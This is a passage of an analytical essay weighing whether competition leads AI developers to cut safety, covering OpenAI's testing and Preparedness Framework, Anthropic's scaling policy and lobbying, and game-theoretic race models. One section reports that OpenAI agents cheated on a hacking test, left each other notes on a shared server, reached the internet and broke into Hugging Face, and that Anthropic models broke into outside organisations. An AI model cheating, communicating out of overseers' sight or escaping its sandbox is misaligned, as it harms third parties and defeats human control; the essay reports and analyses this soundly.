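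Competition clearly caused this emergency, and the episode is good evidence that developers speed up when a rival catches up with them, but it is weak evidence that they cut safety to do so. Castanet's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares 'code red' to improve ChatGPT* says OpenAI put off work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. None of that is safety work, and delaying a health agent might even have avoided some harm. Altman also wanted ChatGPT to refuse fewer requests, which could mean removing a useful safeguard or just fixing a chatbot that wouldn't answer harmless questions.

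### Did OpenAI shorten its safety tests?

The most direct allegation of a safety cut came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models for dangers. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the change reckless and thought the company should be getting more cautious. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who described the tests as less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing the dangers.

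Testing might take less time for innocent reasons. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the newspaper's report, that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests to keep up. Checking a modest update to a familiar model should be quicker than checking GPT-4, which was a large advance on anything OpenAI had released before. A computer can also run tests in an afternoon that would take people weeks.

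But automation is a better explanation for shorter testing than for less thorough testing. Some dangers take time to find, because a tester has to learn what a model can do and then think of ways to misuse it. So OpenAI probably did give up some safety here. The evidence that competition was the cause is decent but circumstantial. City AM describes the company as racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, and an early release is worth more when rivals are close. Still, a company without rivals would also earn money sooner by testing for less time, and nobody outside OpenAI can say which reason mattered more.

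Critics have also complained that developers publish safety documents late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, which describes a model's tests and limitations, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without an equivalent document, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Outsiders need these documents to check a company's claims. But a company can test a model properly and write up the results late, so a missing document is weak evidence that the company skipped tests, and even weaker evidence that competition was the reason.

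### A rule that depends on what rivals do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for handling models that could cause severe harm. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Since April 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism. The criticism is understandable because the clause makes OpenAI's precautions depend partly on another company's, as in a race to the bottom.

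OpenAI set four conditions on making this adjustment. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

There is a sensible argument for a rule like this. Suppose a rival releases a model that helps people design computer viruses, with no safeguards. If OpenAI then restricts an equally capable model, criminals will use the rival's, and OpenAI will lose its honest customers without preventing much crime. This is the replaceability argument again, and it works best when the two models are close substitutes. If OpenAI's model is better, cheaper or easier to use, releasing it adds to the danger.

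The conditions also let OpenAI decide for itself whether they have been met, and a company that is losing customers has a reason to find that the extra risk is small. If several developers adopted such clauses, each could respond to the last developer's adjustment with a slightly smaller one, and safeguards could fall a long way without anyone breaking the rules. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards, but not that OpenAI has cut them.

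The framework has since placed some burdens on OpenAI. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July, but OpenAI says that the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), so the report is weak evidence either way.

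### Did haste cause the break-in at Hugging Face?

The July 2026 break-in is the most serious and best-documented incident on record. OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a hacking test they were supposed to work on separately and without internet access.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents' behaviour stemmed from training. The model mainly responsible came partly from a training run in which agents cheated more and more, for instance by searching for hidden files, and were rewarded for it. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these. Most of the agents already had the required answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly assumed that the test would also check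 how they had found it. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

OpenAI's setup made this possible. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability. Many of the agents also shared one login for a server that supplied them with software. They used the server to leave notes for one another. It could also reach the internet, and they found ways to get out through it.

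People at OpenAI had several chances to stop this. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. They advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 5, after the agents had overloaded the server, OpenAI took it offline and began to repair the weaknesses.
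- On July 7, it resumed the tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.
- On July 20, OpenAI connected its own agents with the attack.

Haste could have mattered most in the decisions to let the test continue and then to restart it so quickly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) leads with the earlier alarm for this reason. A company under less pressure might have kept its agents switched off until it understood what they had been doing. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance. If so, they may have restarted the tests because they thought the problem was fixed, and a company under no time pressure could have made the same mistake.

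OpenAI lists four patterns in the agents' behaviour as contributing causes: cheating, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and picking up goals from one another. It doesn't list competition, though a company has little reason to volunteer that it rushed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) couldn't settle whether competition contributed. Three researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation. Redwood Research explains that their agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, so they weren't tasked with examining why managers made their decisions.

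METR has since called for fuller investigations. According to The Decoder, these could take weeks or months and would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. To find out whether competition played a part, investigators would also need to see release schedules and internal messages, and to ask the staff on duty on June 27 what they thought would happen if they stopped the test.

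Anthropic also disclosed, in July 2026, that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Because Anthropic puts so much emphasis on safety, a similar accident there could mean that racing makes everyone careless, but it could also mean that nobody yet knows how to contain agents this capable. On the published evidence, the models' behaviour and faults in the test systems explain how the OpenAI break-in happened. Haste may explain why staff didn't prevent it, but that remains a suspicion.

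### Models that developers held back

Competition does not always lead developers to release a finished model to all their customers. In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Google did the same with Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Each decision gave rivals a chance to win customers who would have paid for the model.

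After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also delayed some training runs and added monitoring that, Constantin reports, takes about 20% extra computing power. That is a lot for a company whose main constraint is computing power, and accepting it is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers will always choose speed.

But these examples are less reassuring than they look. The commercial reasons for caution described earlier apply here too, so holding back a model that can break into other companies may be good business even in a race. Developers also showed this restraint after dangerous capabilities had become hard to deny. That is little evidence of whether they would give up as much to avoid a danger that hadn't yet appeared, such as a model that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards.

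Withholding a model from the public doesn't remove the danger either. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A developer can also use an unreleased model to help build the next one, so it can keep up with competitors without selling the model.

Some companies now say they can't solve this alone. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes OpenAI as pleading for outside help with slowing down. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* raises the possibility that the industry's calls for a slowdown are a strategic retreat. The calls at least show that developers either believe the competitive pressure is real or want the public to believe it is.

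### What would have happened without a race?

To show that a developer cut safety because of competition, researchers would have to compare it with a similar developer that had no competitors, and none has ever existed. OpenAI, Google and the other developers have been rivals for as long as they have been building frontier models, and a company that quit to escape the pressure would no longer be building them.

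The next best comparison is between the same company at different times. OpenAI did much of its testing of GPT-4 before ChatGPT started the commercial race. By 2025 it had several close rivals and reportedly tested for only days. That fits well with the claim that racing cuts safety work. But in between, OpenAI also gained experience, automated many of its tests and started releasing smaller updates, all of which could shorten testing. It also committed more than $1 trillion to computing suppliers, according to Castanet, while making no profit. With commitments that large, it would need revenue quickly even without rivals.

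Other industries show that competition can lead companies to cut safety. Homeland Security Newswire cites the Boeing 737 Max. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the airliner's limitations, and people died as a result. But Boeing had one large rival and had been regulated for decades, so we can't infer from its failure how often AI developers will fail in the same way, or how much safer they would be without competitors.

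Competition may even have made some developers more careful, as defenders of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (its published safety rules) believe. A company with no rivals might have tested every model for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or it might have tested less because unhappy customers would have had nowhere else to go.

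## Does a safety-focused developer lower the risk or speed up the race?

Anthropic's founders believed that competition could push companies into releasing untrustworthy AI systems, but they still started a competing company. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives their reasons, and Amodei has added to them in later essays. They thought that powerful AI was coming with or without them, and that research on making it safe needed the most capable models. They also thought that a company near the frontier could set standards for its rivals and inform the law, and that if somebody was going to build powerful AI first, it should be somebody careful. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

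### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

Anthropic's argument in 2023 started from scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. The computing power used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so anyone with enough money could keep training larger ones. In a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares AI progress to a bus that people can steer but can't stop. If he is right, a careful company that stays out gives up its chance to influence how AI develops without slowing it down.

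But Anthropic's founders had helped to speed up the race. By Anthropic's own account, several of them worked out the scaling laws in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3, the model that made OpenAI the leader in language AI. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book about OpenAI that Dario Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot, and that some colleagues argued for a more gradual approach. Google had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, but its leaders wouldn't pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have got $1 billion for such a project without a clear idea of what it was for.

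Even if powerful AI was inevitable, it may not have had to come so soon. If the founders' work at OpenAI brought it forward by two years, safety researchers have two fewer years to work before it arrives. Nobody knows the real figure, and it could be small, since chips were getting cheaper and some of Google's researchers already wanted to build larger models.

The argument that others would build the technology anyway is much stronger now than it was in 2020. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek would carry on, and most of Anthropic's customers would presumably move to one of them, so closing the company probably wouldn't achieve much. But the argument is a poor excuse for having sped up the technology when few others were willing to pay for it.

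### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic said a major reason it exists is to do safety research on highly capable models. Some of the worst dangers, such as an AI that successfully deceives its testers, might appear only in systems about as capable as people. Some safety methods also need a capable model to work. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, which a weak model does badly. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need to study them to prove it.

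The company has produced useful work this way. Anthropic (2026) reports developing increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Part of the benefit is reducing a risk that Anthropic itself created by building the model. But other companies can copy the method, and some have adopted similar classifiers.

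Researchers can also study models they didn't build. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and examine their internals, and METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents as visitors. But visitors see only what the company agrees to show them, and downloadable models have usually been somewhat behind the best ones. Having a frontier model in-house seems to be a real advantage, though it is hard to say how much safety research would be impossible without it.

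Safety research can also speed up the race. In 2017, Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI with human preferences. People compare two of a model's attempts at a task, a second model learns to predict which attempt they will prefer, and the first model learns to score well on those predictions. OpenAI later used this method to turn an awkward research model into ChatGPT, which started a commercial race. Anthropic acknowledges a long-running debate about whether the method counts as safety research, and argues that it does because later safety methods build on it. This argument seems right.

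Defenders of safety-focused developers sometimes argue that these companies increase safety spending by a much larger proportion than capability spending. As a made-up example, suppose the world spends $100 billion on making AI more capable and $100 million on making it safe. A company that adds $1 billion to each raises capability spending by 1% and multiplies safety spending by 11. However, a developer has to spend far more on capability than on safety to stay at the frontier. Extra money may also help capability research more, because a company can buy a larger training run, while safety research may depend on a series of discoveries that more money can't speed up.

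Staying close to the front has become very expensive. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round before it sold shares to the public. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 essay, complains that the essay doesn't discuss the incentives of founders, funders or employees, who would all have strong reasons to go faster. The essay admits that safety-minded research could accelerate dangerous technology. It calls managing this a balancing act, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would succeed when other companies had not.

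### Did rivals copy Anthropic's safety rules?

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It made "if-then" commitments, under which Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if, for instance, a model became able to help people make biological weapons. Each set of safeguards was called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank because it didn't yet know what such capable models would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

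Anthropic hoped that rivals would write similar policies, starting a race to the top. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging both. The timing fits, but METR had already been promoting such policies, and the British government had asked developers to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI and Google might well have published similar policies without Anthropic's example, perhaps later or in less detail.

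Publishing a safety framework takes little effort, so how companies behaved afterwards matters more. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and says that the need to comply with its own policy pushed staff to build better classifiers. OpenAI introduced comparable protections against biological misuse for GPT-5, although it had other reasons not to help people make biological weapons. But OpenAI's safety testing reportedly shrank from months to days after it had adopted a framework. The frameworks seem to have led companies to add particular safeguards, but there is little sign that they slowed any company down.

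Anthropic had also loosened its policy. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner and a fierce critic of the company, traced several changes. The 2023 version committed Anthropic to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and Samin says later versions dropped this without an announcement. The first version also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. Anthropic removed this promise in October 2024 and, according to Samin, acknowledged the removal only in the changelog of the following version. In May 2025, a week before releasing its first model under ASL-3, it narrowed its requirement for protection against theft by employees.

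Version 3.0, in February 2026, went much further by dropping the pledge to pause regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

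Anthropic gives two further reasons. The first is that its tests were hard to interpret. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The second reason is that no company could put some safeguards in place alone. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that stopping a top-priority operation by the world's most capable hackers is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

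The new policy therefore lists separately what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The lists differ most for AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to argue strongly that nobody, including hackers backed by a powerful state and the developer's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans are more modest. It will attempt ambitious security research, monitor all its critical development work and publish the results for outside review. It must also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Many of its goals are public targets on which it will grade itself, and it expressly says that these are not hard commitments. It has promised to follow its industry-wide recommendations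 in some situations where it is confident that rivals are doing so too. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the change as abandoning many commitments, including a commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's article, a reader asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand.

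Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) defends the new version of Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky, who advocated for it within the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't adhere to similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought the policy was more binding. His readers argued about an earlier description of such policies, which included a promise to delay development if safeguards weren't ready. One thought it would be odd to read into this an unstated exception for cases where rivals don't delay.

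Given the warning, it seems too strong to say that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise. But in a race, a pledge to pause matters most when rivals won't pause, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge because it expected that they wouldn't. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had allowed itself to respond to less careful rivals. Whether Anthropic was following OpenAI or just reacting to the same pressure, both companies' policies had become less demanding, and so more alike.

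### Did Anthropic help or hinder regulation?

A law that bound every developer would remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge, so the company's lobbying deserves at least as much attention as its own rules. In July 2023, Amodei told the US Senate that he favoured mandatory testing and auditing, with standards that models would have to meet before release.

The following year, California's legislature considered SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, and an early version let the state sue over inadequate plans before any harm had occurred. Anthropic asked legislators to remove this power. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, and that its own policy was less than a year old and had proved ambiguous the first time staff applied it to a product. Anthropic preferred to hold companies responsible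 for the catastrophes they caused, and it opposed creating a new state agency to set and enforce the rules.

By Samin's count, legislators met five of Anthropic's requests in full and three in part, and rejected one. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it didn't formally support the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. Samin believes the company was trying to kill the bill or water it down. A defender replied that the strong bill couldn't pass and that Anthropic was trying to weaken it enough to get it through.

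Anthropic's worry about writing rules too early looks reasonable in hindsight. By 2026 the company couldn't tell whether its models had passed thresholds its own staff had written, and a state official would probably have done no better. But waiting for a catastrophe before holding anyone responsible makes little sense when the catastrophe might leave no one alive to bring a case. Anthropic also complained in 2026 that governments had moved slowly on AI safety, without mentioning that it had opposed some of the strongest powers in the most ambitious American bill.

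Anthropic's record on narrower laws is better. It endorsed California's SB 53 before the bill became law in 2025. The act requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, which makes a version of the voluntary frameworks mandatory. GovAI agrees that these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This is the best evidence that a leading developer can influence the law by setting an example. But the benefit is limited, because requiring developers to publish plans doesn't by itself make the plans good or slow any developer down.

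Anthropic was less helpful on the RAISE Act while it was still a bill. Jack Clark, a co-founder who then led the company's policy work, warned that New York could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations and that this was a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, answered that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on the computing power for a model, and that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations. Samin calls Clark's statement a lie. Clark may have meant companies that spend that much but are still much smaller than Google, though most readers would have pictured a start-up. Anthropic now cites the RAISE Act as an example of the rules its policy was meant to encourage.

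### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic already worked with the military but refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement respected the same two limits. Critics doubted that its wording was as strict, and OpenAI revised it a few days later to address surveillance more explicitly.

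People who believe in a race to the bottom can point out that a rival took the business almost immediately. Those who believe in a race to the top can reply that OpenAI felt it had to claim Anthropic's limits as its own, then tighten the contract when people weren't convinced. Anthropic was clearly willing to lose a powerful customer over a principle about how the government may use AI, but refusing a customer is very different from delaying a more capable model. In the same week, Anthropic had published version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the pledge to pause.

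### Is it better for a careful developer to be first?

A developer with a comfortable lead can slow down before the most dangerous stage and spend the time on safety. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argues similarly that democracies should be strong enough to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. In the race models, a cautious entrant lowers the risk only under some conditions, and the industry's history is another reason to doubt that it does.

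Several of the leading developers were founded because someone feared another developer. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, already thought that AI might wipe out humanity. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year, Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI after disagreements over its direction and founded Anthropic. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023, and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

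Each founder may have been right to distrust the previous company, but the industry now has more competitors as a result, several of which exist partly because their founders wanted a safer alternative. Some of these founders also wanted to run their own company, and investors would have funded new AI developers even if they had made no claims about safety.

GPT-3 was an early test of the idea of a careful leader. According to Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have time to make them safe before others caught up. OpenAI did get ahead, but in June 2020 it began offering GPT-3 to outside developers, and interest in large language models spread through the industry. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving had been circulating a memo from his time at OpenAI in favour of scaling up language models, and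 the laboratory put more resources into them because of GPT-3. Rivals had learned what to build from OpenAI's success, and its lead began to shrink.

Amodei could reply that he now runs his own company because he didn't control OpenAI. But Anthropic also has investors and paying customers, and a lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to use it up. Anthropic promised in 2023 that if AI safety looked unsolvable, it would sound the alarm so that the world could prevent the development of dangerous AI. It also said that it should act as though safety might be unsolvable until it had enough evidence to the contrary. Samin asks what finding would ever trigger the alarm, and notes that in July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that developers will have no way to control the technology. Amodei's call for industry-wide limits in the autumn of 2026 could be a partial answer,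 but Anthropic has not published a test that outsiders could use to determine when it considers the problem unsolvable.

### Did Claude 3 break a promise?

The case for frontier research justifies having a model close to the best, but it doesn't obviously justify releasing one that is better than everyone else's. Several people understood Anthropic to have ruled out such a release. When the company released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it said the model outperformed its peers on most common tests and was pushing the boundaries of AI capabilities.

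Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had believed the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that left him with a similar impression: Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research but release only second-best ones. Samin reports that Nishad Singh, another early investor and a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, got the same impression. Some Anthropic employees replied that the company had never explicitly committed to this and had at most generally been trying to do it at the time.

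The public record supports a looser understanding. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally didn't publish capability research because it didn't want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, then started to deploy Claude once its gap with the best public models had narrowed. In a podcast that same month, Amodei said Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or trying to build models much bigger than other companies'. These are statements of intent, and none rules out ever releasing the best model.

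Memories of private conversations are weaker evidence. Samin quoted an Anthropic employee as saying the company wanted to stay near the front but not at it. He withdrew the quotation and apologised after learning it was someone else's recollection of what the employee had said. Still, several people with no obvious reason to invent the story came away with much the same impression. Amodei may have made a promise, spoken too loosely to people who were hoping for one, or sincerely described a plan that he later changed. In any case, Anthropic should have told its supporters plainly that it now intended to compete for the lead.

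Claude 3 probably had only a small effect on the race. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a year earlier, and Google had already announced a comparable model. If Claude 3 did make OpenAI hurry, OpenAI more likely saved time on safety testing or product design than on training, because shorter training would have produced a worse model. No public evidence shows that OpenAI cut back on testing or design because of Claude 3.

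A release can also help rivals by showing them that something is possible. When OpenAI added a feature that let GPT fill in missing text in the middle of a document, an outsider quickly guessed how it might work. The idea was that GPT can only add to the end of a text, but a developer could move the middle of each training document to the end, so that the model learns to write it last. The release of Claude 3 may have given rivals similar hints, though OpenAI had been working on its next models for a year and may not have needed them.

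### Samin's charge and the replies

Samin published his full case in November 2025, before version 3.0 and the Pentagon dispute. He argues that Anthropic's leaders are untrustworthy, that the company behaves much like any other developer trying to win the race, and that employees who work on making its models more capable should consider stopping. He also doubts that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors, could restrain the company's leaders when it mattered.

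One of his best-documented complaints, unrelated to racing, concerns agreements that Anthropic asked some departing employees to sign. These forbade them to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. After this became public in July 2024, the co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about this. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his had been very explicit that he could not discuss its existence. Anthropic released people from the agreements, but McCandlish's description of them was wrong in at least Nanda's case.

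Other charges are harder to check. For example, Samin says that in December 2024 Clark urged a congressman to support a federal law overriding state AI laws. Samin names no source, and a reader pointed out that the congressman may already have been planning such a law by then.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who disclosed that most of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, objected that "untrustworthy" is too vague to be useful. He wanted Samin to say which standard Anthropic had failed and how it compared with other AI companies, or with companies in general. Ngo also argued that leaders sometimes have to change their minds, and that a careful critic would try to tell this apart from deception. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said that he knew of private information that weighed against Samin's charge and had written down the conditions under which he would resign.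 He added that most people he talks to think the situation would be worse if Anthropic didn't exist. As another participant complained, outsiders have to take his word for this.

Samin answers the point about changing minds by arguing that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, they would sometimes become stricter, whereas they nearly always move towards OpenAI's position. This is a good argument against treating each change as an isolated accident. It is weaker evidence of dishonesty, because an honest company would also have moved in one direction as rivals sped up and the US government lost interest in safety rules. The honest explanation is hardly better for anyone worried about racing, because it means that a company founded to resist competitive pressure yields to it even when its leaders mean well.

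Some of the disagreement is about how likely catastrophe is. A former critic who now supports Anthropic thinks it fairly unlikely, and credits the company with showing that the best model can also be the best behaved. He grants that if catastrophe is likely, none of this matters much, because Anthropic has been advancing AI capabilities when everyone should have been pausing.

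## Would the risk fall if one developer slowed down?

A developer can accept that everyone should be pausing and still doubt that pausing alone would do any good. The reply "if we stop, others will continue" is easier to judge once we break it into steps:

1. If one developer slows down, its rivals will carry on about as fast as before.
2. The rivals' AI will be at least as dangerous as the AI the developer would have built.
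3. So one developer's restraint won't make a catastrophe any less likely.
4. Restraint would cost the developer its lead, and whatever good it could have done with that lead.
5. Nobody has a duty to make a costly sacrifice that achieves nothing.

The first, second and fourth premises are empirical, and the fifth is moral. The third follows from the first two only if rivals also take over the work that the developer gives up. Taking one of five drunk drivers off a road makes it safer, even if the other four drive as badly as ever, unless they also make all of the fifth one's journeys. So we need to know how rivals respond, and whether the danger comes from each separate project or just from the technology arriving, whoever builds it.

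### How much does one developer's restraint achieve?

Gan estimates this with the takeoff model described earlier, in which three racing developers each spend half their compute on capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan holds one developer to a lower share and calculates how the other two would respond.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three obey the same limit | Fraction of the common rule's benefit |
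|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Gan correctly concludes that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But a fall from 75% to 57% is still large, and it contradicts the third premise. Most of the fall doesn't depend on how the two rivals react. By the model's formula for hazard, the probability would drop to about 61% even if neither reacted, because one of three dangerous projects would have nearly stopped.

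The result depends on the model's assumptions that each developer has its own compute and causes a third of the danger, and that rivals don't take over what a developer gives up by slowing down. In reality, its researchers, customers and chip orders would probably go to its rivals, which would then move faster, though it is unclear how much this matters. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, AGI becomes safer when fewer firms share a fixed pool of resources, so the world might be somewhat better off even if rivals took over everything the developer gave up.

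The fourth premise holds up well. The developer that cuts its research to 0.06% finishes the takeoff about four years after its rivals. Under Gan's formulas, its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to roughly 1%, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though everyone is safer. A profit-maximising company wouldn't do this, and its shareholders might well object if it tried.

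Rivals can also respond to restraint by speeding up. When one of three equal developers slows down slightly, the other two each become more likely to win. This gives them a reason for caution, because they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But it also moves their odds closer to even, and a month's head start matters most in a close contest. Gan shows that the reason for caution outweighs the reason to hurry only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving developer keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of developers. That is 3 times with three developers and 8 times with four. When there are many developers, a slight slowdown by one could therefore make the others speed up unless the prize is very large.

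Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge to go slowly together would collapse, since each developer would gain by breaking it. However, developers in this model choose one pace for the whole takeoff, so they can't retaliate if a rival cheats, and fear of retaliation can't deter anyone from cheating.

### When would a rival slow down too?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can react to each other. Each firm chooses how fast to improve its AI, from a standstill to full speed, and can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with, rises at a steady rate, g, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk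 may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold.

In this model, racing means going at full speed, and pacing means catching up with the threshold and then rising as fast as it does. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by only (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it either way.

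The firms' behaviour depends on how these two amounts compare with the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the safety threshold. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it lies between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
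- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a firm would do better to slow down for a while even against a rival that never does.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which is in the middle region. By the model's formulas, two evenly matched firms at the threshold would both rather pace together, for a payoff of 0.40 each, than race, for 0.345 each. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, its payoff drops from 0.345 to 0.340, so neither firm will slow down first, even though each would if the other did.

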